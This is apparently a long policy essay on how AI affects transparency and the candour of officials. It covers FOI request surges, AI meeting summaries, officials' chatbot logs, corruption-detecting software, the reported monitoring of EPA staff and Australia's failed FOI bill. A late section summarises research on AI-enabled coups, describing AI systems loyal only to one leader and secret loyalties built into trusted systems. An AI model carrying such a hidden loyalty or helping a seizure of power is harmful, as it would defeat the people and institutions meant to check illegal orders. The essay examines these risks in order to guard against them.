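L is the share of questions that the public record can answer, R is the share of those that the system gets right, and G is the share of all questions that it gets right by luck. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions about what committee members privately think. The record holds the answers to 40 of them, and the AI gets 30 of those right. It guesses the other 60 and gets 20 right. Its score is L × R + G = 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 50%, which makes it look as if the record revealed half of the answers, although the AI learned only 30 of them from it.

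Even when the language models supported an answer with a quotation, the answer was right only between 49% and 73% of the time, depending on the model. They produced the quotation alongside the answer instead of working out the answer from it. Results from invented firms are only a rough guide to real officials, but an AI profile of a councillor could plausibly contain genuine quotations and still be wrong on many points. Edmond Genet produced a similarly misleading account of Madison in 1808.

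Al Ameen also tested ways of hiding facts from AI. When a fact appeared in only one place, replacing the precise statement with a vaguer true one always hid it from all four language models, and took 40% less editing than deleting the statement. The easiest way for officials to protect themselves from AI may therefore be to speak in generalities, as Greenspan feared the Federal Reserve's members would. But remarks vague enough to hide an official's views from AI will often hide them from colleagues too.

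### Requests that a chatbot suggests

British central government bodies received 94,526 freedom of information (FOI) requests in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 and the most since monitoring began in 2005 (Markson, 2026, *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*). Scottish public bodies received 111,241 in 2025–26, up 13% and also a record (Scottish Information Commissioner, 2026, *Open Update*).

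AI is responsible for some freedom of information (FOI) requests. Ben Worthy, a political scientist who studies FOI, told the House of Commons Procedure Committee that he had twice surveyed local government FOI officers, who thought AI had helped with 5% of requests in January 2025 and 11% a year later. At the same hearing, Warren Seddon, who directs FOI work at the Information Commissioner's Office, described a new poll in which about 12% of people said they had made a request because a chatbot suggested it while they were researching something.

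Combining Worthy's percentages with the central government totals gives a rough estimate of how much of the increase in requests is due to AI. For every 100 requests in 2024, there were 114 in 2025. If people used AI for 5% of requests in 2024 and 11% in 2025, the number of AI-assisted requests rose from 5 to 12.5. That rise of 7.5 is about half of the total increase of 14. The real share could be smaller, since some of these people would have asked anyway, or larger, since officers cannot always recognise AI writing. Local and central government may also differ.

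Appeals have grown faster than requests. The ICO received 10,713 complaints in the last financial year, up 40% from 7,639. Historically, complaints had risen by 20–25% every five years. In Scotland, appeals rose by 83%, from 593 to 1,084. According to the Scottish Information Commissioner's *New measure aims to protect FOI rights from danger of 'AI overload'* (2026), two applicants submitted 120 appeals within two months, all apparently generated by AI. These appeals account for almost a quarter of the year's increase. The commissioner closed the cases before investigating them. He can now limit each person to five live appeals, but had not used this power as of June 2026.

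Seddon thinks AI gives people the confidence to persist. Someone who would once have accepted a refusal can now ask a chatbot how to challenge it and receive two pages of legal-sounding argument. He admitted he had no hard evidence that AI caused the surge, but complaints about solicitors had also risen by 52%, which suggests a cause outside the FOI system. mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026) is more cautious. It describes the question as unsettled and cites a dispute over similar claims in Australia.

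According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first published in May, current version dated October 22), a public body must answer an AI-written request if it meets the usual legal conditions. The body may refuse requests that are excessively burdensome, repetitive or meant only to disrupt its work. FOI officers told the ICO that AI requests are often long and unclear. Rosenbaum agrees in *Asking for more* that they tend to be wordy and to ask for the same thing in several ways, but says they have improved. Some officers in Worthy's surveys, however, found that AI had made requests more to the point.

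The effect on candour depends mainly on how much all this raises the chance that somebody will read an official's advice. On the figures for 2005 to 2015, the Information Commissioner overruled about one in 90 section 35 refusals. If complaints about such refusals rose by 40%, as complaints in general did, and succeeded as often as before, the figure would be about one in 64. The risk would be noticeably higher but still small. Many requests also have nothing to do with policy advice. Seddon described FOI as a very local tool, and 40–45% of complaints to the ICO concern local government.

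The surge also gives officials some protection by slowing the system down. The ICO's caseload has risen from under 1,500 to nearly 4,000. A case now waits about eight months before work starts, and Seddon expected the wait to reach 16 months by the end of the financial year. A department that wrongly refuses to release a memo can therefore keep it secret until well after the policy debate has ended. Prat's model suggests that such a delay is good for candour, but this one is an unintended result of understaffing, and it holds back memos about scandals just as much.

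### Council meetings that few people attended

AI coverage of local meetings is common in the United States, where many councils already put recordings and documents online. One AI-assisted guide to New York City's public proceedings, citymeetings.nyc, downloads council meetings from Legistar, the system the City Council uses to manage its meetings and bills. The guide's developer hopes to cover other governments. A smaller site, Hearing Hearings, offers summaries and transcripts of 46 council hearings, including the budget hearings for the 2027 fiscal year.

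Most such tools summarise automatic transcripts, so mistakes can enter in both the transcript and the summary. A four-hour meeting at the speaking rate used above contains 36,000 words, and software that gets 98% of them right makes 720 errors. Most will be harmless, but a missing "not" reverses a councillor's position, and someone who reads only the summary can't tell. citymeetings.nyc acknowledges errors in its transcripts.

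City Bureau, a journalism organisation in Chicago, instead trains and pays residents of more than 20 cities to take notes at local meetings. Its *Many Organizations Are Using AI Coverage* (2026) describes a tool that draws on more than 15,000 of these notes, covering 30 municipalities. AI drafts a briefing on a public body's background, regular speakers, recent topics and jargon, and human editors check it. The briefing is for people about to attend a meeting, who often have not followed the earlier debate. Unlike a tool that searches meetings for embarrassing remarks, it should help them understand officials' reasons, which Nguyen worried the public would not do.

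A council's records leave a lot out even when they are easy to access. *Keys to the City Council* traces one New York bill, introduced in August 2022. The council held a hearing of several hours in March 2023, then revised and passed the bill in December. The public record contains 18 documents, including every version of the bill, transcripts and written testimony, nearly all from the bill's introduction, hearing and passage. Members presumably negotiated the changes in the nine months between the hearing and the final version, but that period left almost nothing for AI to transcribe. Someone using AI can compare the two versions and see exactly what changed, but would have to guess who gave up what.

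None of these projects reports how many people use its summaries or whether council members have changed how they talk. Members who have never heard of the tools have no reason to respond to them. The first sign of an effect may be a campaign opponent quoting a member's remarks from a forgotten meeting.

### Officials' own conversations with chatbots

Councillors know that an open meeting is public, but staff who type a question into a chatbot may not have thought of it as creating a record. In the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), the lawyer Steve Zansberg collects cases in which people have asked for these chatbot conversations.

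In 2025, journalists reported on ChatGPT logs they had obtained from two cities under Washington state's public records law. Staff had used ChatGPT to draft policy documents, summarise public comments and answer residents. The mayor of Bellingham wrote to the state asking it to fund a Native American tribe, and half of the letter came word for word from ChatGPT. The journalists also reported an alleged attempt to use AI prompts to rig a bidding process. The Texas Department of Transportation has also released many of its employees' conversations with ChatGPT.

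Other bodies have refused to release chatbot records. The federal housing department cited the deliberative process privilege when a legal group asked for the prompts and answers behind its policies. Colorado Springs withheld its mayor's chatbot conversations from a television station, partly on the same ground. Zansberg wrote in September 2026 that no court had published a ruling on how records laws apply to officials' conversations with chatbots. A court would first have to decide whether a conversation is a public record, then whether an exemption covers it.

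Zansberg argues that people need the prompts, training data and algorithms to understand how government reached a policy, just as they are entitled to know who contributed to it. This is persuasive when AI produces a decision or a large part of one. But knowing who advised a minister is different from reading everything the minister asked them. A prompt can reveal an official's doubts, ignorance or half-formed plan, while the chatbot's answer reveals little about the official. Releasing only the answers would protect candour better, but it would also hide the official's request, which is the key evidence in a case like the alleged bid-rigging.

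The position is clearer in Britain, where the Information Commissioner's Office advises that freedom of information law covers both the prompts and the answers when staff use AI for work. If the tool keeps old conversations, the public body must search them when they are relevant to a request. The body cannot withhold an AI answer just because the answer is wrong, but it should explain its doubts to the requester. Exemptions for policy advice still apply.

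This gives officials a reason to choose tools that keep no history, much as some British ministers and advisers deleted their WhatsApp messages during the pandemic. The ICO advises moving official material from the chatbot into the organisation's own records system, which should have rules on how long to keep it. This would preserve the parts of a conversation that affected a decision without keeping every stray question forever.

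### Superiors who watch money

A resident who dislikes a councillor's remark can complain, publicise it or wait for the next election, whereas a superior who dislikes an official's remark may be able to end that official's career the same week. China has used AI to monitor officials for longer than most countries, and its best-known systems mainly look for corruption.

*Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (Chen, 2019) describes an experimental system that cross-referenced data on the work and personal lives of government workers. It had helped catch 8,721 officials, although it ran in only 30 counties and cities. Officials resisted it, and some places reportedly switched it off.

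Fanatical Futurist (2019), a technology blog, retells the story in more detail. When a result passed a set threshold, the system alerted the authorities, and a superior could quietly warn the person before the misconduct got worse. A researcher on the project said its designers had chosen poor and isolated places to avoid large-scale resistance from bureaucrats, especially powerful ones.

The total of 8,721 goes back to 2012 and counts only people the system caught. Nobody can say how accurate the system was without knowing how many officials it wrongly flagged. Officials who resisted it were not necessarily corrupt, because honest people may also object to software that examines their private lives.

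A newer system in Zhejiang province checks public tenders. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, AI flagged several tenders, and investigators who followed the lead found that Feng Jiang, an administrator of state-owned assets, had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe members of the committees that judged the bids. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists this among several cases that the system helped to uncover.

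Stefanie Kam of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes similar uses of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. In March 2025 investigators in the city of Suihua used it to check old-age subsidy data and found payments to three dead people. In another case, it traced a bribe through 20 shell companies in 72 hours, a job that would have taken three months by hand. Kam warns that such systems could also concentrate power in the central party leadership.

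Software that tracks money can be useful even if it is often wrong, because investigators can check its leads against bank records. If 1% of 100,000 contracts are corrupt, a system that flags 80% of the corrupt ones and 2% of the others will produce 800 correct alerts and 1,980 false ones, so more than two-thirds of its alerts will be wrong. Officials who take no bribes can still disagree with their colleagues as freely as before, provided the investigators are fair. The voting experiment in Bologna suggests that such checks improve decisions when members have strong private interests.

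Systems that monitor spending can still end up judging officials' opinions. In early 2026, eight Chinese government agencies issued guidelines on AI in public tenders. According to The Standard, they want the software to supervise review committees' decisions as well as spot irregular bids. A committee member may have good reasons for preferring an unusual bidder, but the software could flag that preference as suspicious. The safe choice is to score each bid roughly as colleagues do, which would defeat the purpose of having a committee.

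### Superiors who watch talk

When software searches for disloyal remarks, there is no equivalent of a bank record to check its findings against. If it flags a sarcastic message as hostile, the writer can only argue about what they meant, and their superior decides.

The best-known report of such a search in a democracy is a Reuters investigation from April 2025, republished by KSL as *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*. Two people told Reuters that Trump appointees at the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency had informed managers that AI was monitoring staff communications, including Microsoft Teams. They said the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, was looking for language hostile to Trump or Musk. A third source gave a similar account. One manager reportedly warned, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what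 you do."

Reuters could not confirm that anyone had used AI in this way. The EPA said it was looking at AI to improve efficiency and was not using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE, but it did not directly say whether it was monitoring staff. The threat was still credible to employees, because the agency had put nearly 600 people on leave since January and planned to cut 65% of its budget. They had to decide whether to express doubts in Teams messages without knowing whether the rumour was true.

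A source also told Reuters that DOGE's own staff communicated through Signal, an app whose messages can disappear after a set time. The administration argued that FOI law did not apply to DOGE, but in March 2025 a federal judge ordered it to start handing over records. If these accounts are right, superiors were learning more about EPA staff while disclosing less to the public about their own work.

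Officials' superiors can also use records made for the public. For example, a party leader who controls nominations or a mayor who appoints the head of planning can use the transcript of a council meeting. Party officials in Vietnam seem to have used delegates' web pages this way.

### Which older findings apply

The AI systems differ from one another about as much as the older settings did. The table compares them on the four features that distinguish transparency regimes and lists the older evidence that seems closest to each.

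| System | What it exposes | Who sees it | Delay | Effort of searching | Closest older evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts and summaries | Talk that was already public | Anyone | Days or less | Minutes | Swiss voting lists, Vietnamese web pages |
| AI-assisted FOI requests | Written records that no exemption covers | The requester, and often everyone | Weeks, or more than a year after a refusal | Depends on how well officials keep files | Interviews with British officials |
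| Officials' chatbot logs | Private questions and drafts | The requester, and often everyone | Weeks or more | Minutes, once released | Federal Reserve transcripts |
| Chinese tender alerts | Bids, payments and committee decisions | Investigators | Little | Almost none | Voting experiment in Bologna |
| Reported scanning of EPA messages | Private talk among colleagues | Political superiors | Little | Almost none | Vietnamese web pages, experiments on audiences |

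The Federal Reserve study is a limited guide to council transcripts because Fed policymakers lost an expectation of privacy that councillors in open meetings never had. AI only makes councillors' words easier to find. The Swiss and Vietnamese cases involved the same kind of change, and both suggest that it matters most when someone who can use the record also controls the speaker's career. Councillors who depend on a party for their nomination should therefore react more than independents. New councillors may also ask fewer questions, as newcomers at the Fed did, but councillors who already speak for the cameras have less spontaneity to lose.

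The interviews with British officials apply only partly to AI-assisted requests. The officials took reassurance from the low chance that anyone would request a given document, and that reassurance grows weaker every year. But their worry about lacking a record does not depend on the number of requests.

The evidence on monitoring by superiors applies most directly to the reports about the EPA. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully when they do not know what their audience wants to hear, but the EPA's staff had reportedly been told exactly what the software was searching for. The studies of the Chinese phone factory and the Zoom volunteers also suggest that monitoring reduces candour. The size of the effect on officials is unknown, since the volunteers had no jobs at stake and the factory workers were not discussing policy.

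Chatbot logs offer the best chance of a new natural experiment. Many officials probably wrote their early prompts expecting no one else to read them, just as the Fed's members spoke before October 1993. When a public body tells its staff that requesters can obtain their conversations, researchers could compare prompts from before and after the announcement, and compare both with prompts from a similar body that made no announcement. They could count how often staff ask for arguments against their own department's policy or admit that they do not understand something. The comparison would work only if staff kept using the same chatbot, so researchers would also need to know how many had moved to personal accounts.

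## Whether transparency only ever increases

AI now exposes officials more, without any change in the law. Some critics of open government think transparency only ever increases and so eventually exceeds the useful level. This claim, called the transparency ratchet, usually means one of three things: governments rarely repeal disclosure rules, anyone who proposes less disclosure looks guilty, or technology increases exposure while the law stays the same. Governments have tried to cut disclosure often enough to test all three.

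### The useful level of exposure

Exposure has passed its useful level when a further increase would do more harm by reducing candour than good by improving accountability. For example, a councillor might gain 10 by steering a contract to a friend but lose 100 if anyone found out, so the scheme stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes 10%. A colleague with doubts about a popular plan might gain 2 by voicing them but lose 5 if the remark circulated, so the colleague speaks until the chance of exposure passes 40%. Raising that chance from 5% to 15% for both prevents the abuse and leaves the colleague willing to speak, but raising it further to 50% silences the colleague without preventing any more abuse.

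Real officials differ in what they stand to gain and lose, so the effects build up gradually. The table gives invented figures for a council with 20 possible abuses and 100 doubts worth hearing.

| Chance that someone finds a given remark | Abuses prevented | Doubts voiced |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 14 | 98 |
| 25% | 18 | 90 |
| 50% | 19 | 70 |
| 100% | 20 | 40 |

If preventing one abuse is worth hearing ten doubts, raising exposure from 10% to 25% gains the equivalent of 40 doubts and loses 8. Going from 25% to 50% gains 10 and loses 20, so the best level is about 25%. If preventing an abuse is worth 40 doubts, even the last step gains 40 and loses 30, so full exposure is best. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real council. Even with perfect measurements, two people could disagree about whether exposure had gone too far because they disagreed about how bad an abuse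 is.

### Governments that cut disclosure

Governments seem to rarely repeal disclosure laws outright, but they often narrow them. Many American state legislatures have become exempt from sunshine laws in recent decades, according to Harden and Kirkland. Legislators justified the exemptions by saying that openness makes deals harder to reach, but the two researchers' results do little to support that argument.

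Colorado's legislature loosened its own open-meetings rules in March 2024. The state's open-meetings law, which voters initiated in 1972, had required legislators to open any meeting where two or more members discussed public business. *Polis signs bill exempting state legislators* (Roberts, 2024) describes two lawsuits that had recently tested the law. The House settled one in September 2023 by agreeing to stop representatives from auto-deleting their messages to one another. In the other, a judge ruled in January 2024 that legislators had broken the law by ranking bills in an anonymous vote.

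The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-157* (2024) provides that written messages between legislators no longer count as meetings, regardless of how many take part. A quorum now requires members to be present at the same time, so a sponsor can talk to a whole committee in small groups without giving notice. "Public business" now mainly means bills that members have introduced or that a committee is considering. The state's records law still covers the messages, but the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, which Roberts directs, expects requesters to get few of them, because that law excludes documents legislators prepare when drafting bills and members may have deleted the rest.

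The sponsors had a reasonable complaint. Julie McCluskie, the House speaker, said that nobody writing a law in 1972 could have imagined how fast people now communicate by phone and email. Legislators had started to text each other instead of talking in a corridor, so a law about meetings came to cover conversations its drafters probably did not have in mind. More of what legislators said to each other became open to the public without a vote, and the legislature then voted to reduce that exposure.

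The Colorado Governor's Office (2024) defended the new law as a matter of the separation of powers. Jon Caldara, a libertarian activist, began a ballot initiative to repeal it. He cited polling that found 51% in favor of repeal, 13% against and 35% undecided, according to Colorado Politics (2024), though a sponsor's own polling is weak evidence of how people would have voted. He gave up because of the cost of collecting more than 124,000 signatures, as KUNC reported in *Group abandons ballot initiative to restore Colorado legislature transparency rules* (2024), and that cost is the main reason the cut in transparency survived.

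In late 2024 Mexico's Congress amended the constitution to abolish INAI, the independent institute that ruled on appeals when federal agencies refused information requests. In March 2025 a new law gave most of its work to a ministry that answers to the president. Mexicans kept the right to request records, but the executive now judges complaints about its own refusals.

None of these governments repealed its disclosure law. They exempted a body, narrowed a definition or removed the adjudicator, so a count of repeals would miss these changes. The legal claim holds better for bodies that cannot write their own rules. Mulroy notes that every state bars a quorum of a local legislative body from conferring outside a public meeting. Colorado's change applied only to state legislators, so its town councillors must still follow the older rules.

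### Australia's failed bill

The best recent evidence that transparency only ever increases comes from Australia, where a government tried to reduce disclosure and failed. Australia's Freedom of Information Act dates from 1982, and reforms in 2010 made it favour release more strongly. In September 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, introduced a bill to partly reverse that shift. Rowland (2025) argued in *Strengthening the Freedom of Information Framework* that the law was "stuck in the 1980s" and that the changes would remove barriers to "frank and fearless advice".

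The bill widened two exemptions. One covers papers prepared for Cabinet, the committee of senior ministers. These are now exempt if submission to Cabinet was their "dominant purpose", but the bill required only that it be "a substantial purpose", according to Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report on the bill. Suppose a department commissions a consultant's report mainly to plan a new programme, but also to support a proposal to Cabinet. A requester has a good chance of getting the report under the current test, but the department could withhold it under the proposed one.

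The other change concerned internal advice, which a department must release unless doing so would, on balance, harm the public interest. The Act lists factors in favour of release but none against. The bill added harm to frank or timely discussion or advice, and harm to the orderly conduct of decision-making, as factors against release. Officials could count such harm "in a particular case or generally". A department could therefore withhold a harmless memo because releasing memos like it might make officials less frank in future. Lord O'Donnell argued much the same in Britain, saying that the damage comes from uncertainty about what will be released.

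The Attorney-General's Department defended the change by citing a 2015 review by Peter Shergold, which found that FOI law was "a significant barrier to frank written advice" and had left a patchy record of decisions. The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the civil service, said that people now routinely request documents about work still under way, and that this deters officials from sharing material in writing. It added that the law defeats its own purpose if officials do not write their advice down.

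Campaigners replied that public servants already have a legal duty to give frank advice. They do, but the duty does not ensure that they give it. A better objection is that the change might not have reassured anyone. *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025), a submission from the Australian information regulator (OAIC), pointed out that the regulator's guidelines already list factors against disclosure. An official who does not trust the present balancing test has little reason to trust it with a longer list of factors.

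Both sides drew on Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. The Public Service Commission said it showed what happens when officials avoid putting serious risks in writing. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into the scheme, saw it as a reason to repeal the Cabinet exemption. The two views are compatible, because officials can be afraid to record warnings and ministers can hide the ones that are recorded. But they point to opposite reforms, and a single scandal can't show which failure is more common.

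### The claim about AI requests

The bill also banned anonymous requests, let agencies refuse requests that would take more than 40 hours to process, and allowed fees, which the press expected to be about $50. Ministers partly justified these limits by pointing to AI. Mark Butler, the health minister, said anonymous requests were inundating the government and that many were surely "AI or bot-generated" and possibly linked to foreign powers.

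Officials could not back up Butler's claim. Johnson (2025) reports in *No bots about it* that in October the Attorney-General's Department told senators it could not identify any request from a bot. Its own agency had 64 applications on its books. At the committee's hearing ten days later, the department said some agencies were receiving requests written with the help of AI, which were often long and hard to understand. British FOI officers also report people using chatbots this way, but this is a much smaller claim than Butler's.

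The most dramatic figure in the committee's report came from the OAIC and involved older technology. Requests to eSafety, the online safety regulator, rose by 2,288% in a year. Most came through a website that campaigners had used to tie up the agency's staff. The department cited the 2020 US election, when software produced thousands of requests to election workers. Washington state responded by letting agencies refuse requests they believed a bot had made.

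Requests to the Department of Home Affairs, which handles immigration, also explain most of the growth. Australian agencies received a record 43,456 requests in 2024–25. Home Affairs received 40% of them after a rise of 46%, so it accounts for about 5,500 of the additional requests. The total grew by about 8,700 if the committee's growth rate of 25% is right, or by about 7,200 if the rate was 20%, as Finance Minister Katy Gallagher told the Senate. Home Affairs was therefore responsible for between about three-fifths and three-quarters of the increase. Some 74% of all requests were for personal information, but only 59% of those to other agencies were. This implies that about 96% of the Home Affairs requests came from people seeking personal information, such as their own immigration files, which poses no threat to frank policy advice.

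Bots may still have made requests, since agencies had no duty to record suspected AI requests and anonymous requests are hard to trace. But ministers had asked parliament to restrict a right because of the threat of bot requests, which nobody had counted.

### Why the bill failed

The committee, chaired by a member of the governing Labor Party, recommended that the Senate pass the bill. The conservative Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock each dissented. According to Pocock's *Senate inquiry condemns deficient FOI bill*, the only outright support among 69 submissions came from government departments and agencies. The House had passed the bill on 6 November 2025, after the government agreed that a journalist, lawyer or friend could make some requests on behalf of someone who wished to stay anonymous. The government withdrew the bill from the Senate on 5 March 2026,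 according to its official page, Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025).

Gallagher told the Australian Senate (2026) that the bill lacked the votes to pass and that the government would bring reform back in another form. Her opponents treated the proposal as an admission of guilt. Former Labor senator Fatima Payman asked, "What do you have to hide?", and the Coalition's Michaelia Cash called the withdrawal a win for democracy. The case for frank advice barely came up, which illustrates the political ratchet.

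But the opponents accepted some limits. Cash agreed that the system needed modernising. The Centre for Public Integrity, whose analysis did much to defeat the bill, supported a power to refuse vexatious requests and, with conditions, the 40-hour cap. A narrower bill might have passed, but the government consulted little and put its most defensible proposals in the same bill as fees and a ban on anonymous requests.

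Looking guilty seems to stop a cut to transparency mainly when the government needs its rivals' votes. Labor held 94 of the 150 seats in the House, where its bill passed despite the same accusations of secrecy. In the Senate, the bill needed the support of either the Greens or the Coalition, as InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026) explains. The leaders of both chambers were the main sponsors of Colorado's bill, and Mexico's ruling parties could gather enough votes to change the constitution. Opposition parties have good reason to refuse such cuts, because they use FOI against ministers. They may care less once in office. The Greens' David Shoebridge, who fought the bill alongside the Coalition, called the Coalition's own record in government "pretty rotten on secrecy".

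Suspicion more clearly affects how politicians argue. Rowland's announcement promised to strengthen FOI. Steve Fenberg, the president of Colorado's Senate, said the purpose of his bill "was never to reduce transparency in any way". If politicians think they cannot openly ask for private discussion, they will describe a cut in transparency as modernisation or clarification, and voters will not get to judge how much transparency to give up for candour.

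Sarah Binder told Reuters, in discussing Kevin Warsh's transcript proposal, that changes on disclosure "are hard to take back", partly, again, because withdrawing disclosure attracts suspicion. But she added that Fed members like to explain themselves because doing so helps them steer expectations about interest rates. A disclosure rule that survives because officials find it useful has not gone beyond the useful level of transparency. Replacing one kind of disclosure with another, as the Bank of England did, may attract less suspicion than withdrawing disclosure altogether.

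### Exposure that grows without a vote

Technology can increase exposure under an unchanged law by helping people request more of what government holds or read more of what it has already published. Officials can easily resist the requests. In Australia, requests reached a record, but people found it harder to get documents. Agencies claimed the Cabinet exemption 128 times in 2022–23 and 245 times in 2024–25, though its wording had not changed. Pocock told the Senate that the share of requests granted had fallen from 59% to 25%, and that reviews of refusals now took 15½ months, up from six. In 2024–25, 79% of the requests for review to the OAIC were about agencies that had not answered in time.

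Governments can't protect published material in the same way. Colorado could exempt its legislators' future text messages, but it can't recall copies of a committee recording that people downloaded years ago. Practical obscurity protected the speakers when the recording was made, and a later law can't restore it. The claim that transparency only ever increases is strongest here, because this one-way change needs no legislation and no politician has to defend it.

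Nothing ensures that scrutiny stops at a useful level. Suppose a local newspaper would gain $500 from a good story about the council, and one in every thousand hours of old recordings contains one. Searching an average hour is then worth 50 cents, so the paper won't pay a reporter $30 an hour to do it without a tip about where to look. If software can search an hour for 10 cents, the whole archive is worth searching. As the price falls further, recordings with a much smaller chance of containing a story become worth searching too.

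The newspaper has no reason to include lost candour in this calculation. If a councillor speaks less freely next year because of the story, that harms the council and its residents. An editor who cared could hold back, but a rival paper or a campaign manager would probably run the same search. When a reporter had to listen to every hour, the expense limited exposure by accident. It may have kept exposure near the useful level in some councils and far below it in others, including those where nobody was watching a corrupt official.

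### Retreat into private channels

So far the councillor with doubts could only speak in the meeting or keep quiet. Suppose the councillor can also phone colleagues privately, which takes trouble worth 1, so the call yields 2 − 1 = 1. Speaking in the meeting yields 2 − 5 × the chance that the remark circulates, so phoning is better once that chance passes 20%. The councillor therefore speaks in public when the chance is 15% but phones when it is 100%. Watching the meeting more closely has removed the doubt from the public record, although colleagues may still hear it one at a time.

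The councillor with the friend can also use the phone and has much more to lose, so will switch to it sooner. Watching meetings more closely therefore catches abuse only if part of the scheme has to leave a trace elsewhere, such as a signed contract or a recorded vote. This weakens the case for exposing deliberation, even for someone who cares only about corruption.

Officials have moved their discussions out of view before. American commissioners switched to working through aides and small groups, British negotiators left civil servants out of the room, and Colorado representatives set their messages to delete automatically. The Australian Public Service Commission has warned about the same shift toward unwritten advice. In each case officials faced less exposure than AI allows, so a larger shift seems likely where private channels are easy to use. The shift will be smaller where officials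 need a record to protect themselves or where a rule makes them act in public.

In Australia, Senator Shoebridge proposed a searchable public database so that people would not have to file requests. This would give officials little reason to hide information if the database held data and decisions, but more if it held their emails and drafts. Senator Pocock suggested using AI to process requests faster, which would help people with a legitimate claim but remove the delay that now shields advice while a policy is still under discussion.

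The evidence gives little support to the claim that governments cannot cut disclosure. It suggests that fear of looking guilty stops them only where they lack the votes to ignore the accusation. The exposure of words already published does seem only to increase. But the public won't necessarily keep learning more about how officials decide, because a council whose meetings are fully searchable could still do most of its arguing by phone.

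## Rules that could protect private discussion and keep officials accountable

Publishing every word of officials' meetings may silence honest doubters and still miss corrupt officials, who can talk by phone instead. But outsiders can monitor more than meetings. Some abuses leave traces that people would take too long to find without software, and AI may make the worst abuse, an illegal seizure of power, easier to attempt.

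### The case for watching officials more closely

Corruption usually shows up in financial records before it shows up in what officials say. In China, software that checks tenders led investigators to bribery by flagging suspicious bids, and bribed officials elsewhere would probably leave a similar trail. Software can also compare every contract a large city signs with every company its councillors' relatives own, which nobody has time to do by hand. Because these programs check contracts and invoices, councillors can argue as freely as before.

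AI could also find missing records by comparing ministers' diaries and phone logs with the department's files. Doing this by hand is so slow that it usually happens only after a scandal.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, give a newer reason. People who seize power have always needed many helpers, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to run ministries, and those helpers can refuse or warn others. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could do much of the helpers' work. A head of government could deploy AI systems loyal only to him, someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others trust, or a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself.

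The more people an illegal order needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or report it. Suppose it needs 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If AI does most of the work and only five people need to know, the chance falls to 23%.

There is a good case for logging what officials tell powerful AI systems to do, because the log may be the only evidence of an order that no human carried out. The case for recording what officials say to one another is much weaker. It is usually possible to tell from the logs whether an official was deliberating, for example by asking whether the law permits emergency rule, or acting, for example by ordering an AI system to lock legislators out of their accounts.

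### The case against

The people best placed to seize power may also control the monitoring. A leader who wants 50 obedient officials needs to know who would refuse orders, and software that reads every staff message could help identify them. If the leader identified 80% of the likely refusers and replaced them with loyalists, each official's chance of refusing would fall from 5% to 1%, and the chance that at least one of the 50 refused would fall from 92% to 39%. The reported search for disloyal messages at the Environmental Protection Agency would be this kind of monitoring, whatever its purpose.

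Powerful people can also use demands for openness to silence critics or exclude evidence. In 2019 the Federation of American Scientists cited the demands by President Trump's allies for the name of the whistleblower who had reported his dealings with Ukraine. The law protected that person's identity, and exposing it would have discouraged others from speaking up. The EPA also proposed to ignore research on hazardous materials unless the underlying data were public, which would have ruled out studies based on confidential medical records.

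Officials who choose what to release can also favour one kind of case over another. Bruno describes how the FBI published documents from its investigation of Hillary Clinton in 2016, citing intense public interest. Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked why the same standard did not apply to the bankers whom the FBI had not recommended for prosecution after the 2008 financial crisis. Bruno suspects that people want more secrecy when their own party is in power and more disclosure when it is not. Lawmakers can avoid some of this bias by setting disclosure rules before they know whom the rules will embarrass.

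The arguments for and against monitoring conflict less than they seem to. Monitoring is easiest to justify for money, orders and gaps in the files, and hardest to justify for conversation, especially when a superior is listening. The rules below differ mainly in how well they separate conversation from the rest.

### A regulator that can block an AI model

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of the US Congress had proposed three bills by December 2026 that would let the government block dangerous AI models. Deciding whether to block a model is a good test for disclosure rules because the companies have billions of dollars at stake and the evidence is often ambiguous.

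Suppose five commissioners vote on whether to block a new AI model. Their staff gave the model 20 attempts to break into a simulated company network, and it succeeded three times. That result is consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 38%, so careful people can disagree about the risk. One commissioner, Ruth, thinks the simulated network was unrealistically weak and that the model is safe enough to release. Another, Paul, also argues for release, but only because the developer has secretly promised him a job.

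Good rules would let Ruth speak and catch Paul. This is difficult because they say much the same things.

### Votes and reasons now, discussion later

A commission could publish each commissioner's vote and written reasons on the day of the decision, report the results as they become known, and release the recorded discussion years later. Prat's model supports the delay because people then judge officials once the results are known. But newcomers at the Federal Reserve asked fewer questions even though the record of their discussions was released only after five years.

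Publishing the votes can also distort them. Suppose outsiders believe that developers have bought one commissioner in ten, that a bought commissioner always votes for release, and that an honest one does so half the time. After a vote for release, their estimate of the chance that the commissioner is corrupt should rise from 10% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45), or 18%. After a vote to block, it should fall to zero. Ruth can therefore protect her reputation by voting to block even when she thinks release is right, as Stasavage's loyal negotiators do when they reject a good deal.

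The results will not fully correct this. If the commission releases the model and somebody uses it to shut down a hospital, everyone will learn that Ruth was wrong, but if it blocks a harmless model, nobody may ever find out. Commissioners who expect the public to judge them by results therefore have a reason to block too much. The regulator can reduce this bias by retesting blocked models later or by tracking what happens when another company releases a model with similar abilities.

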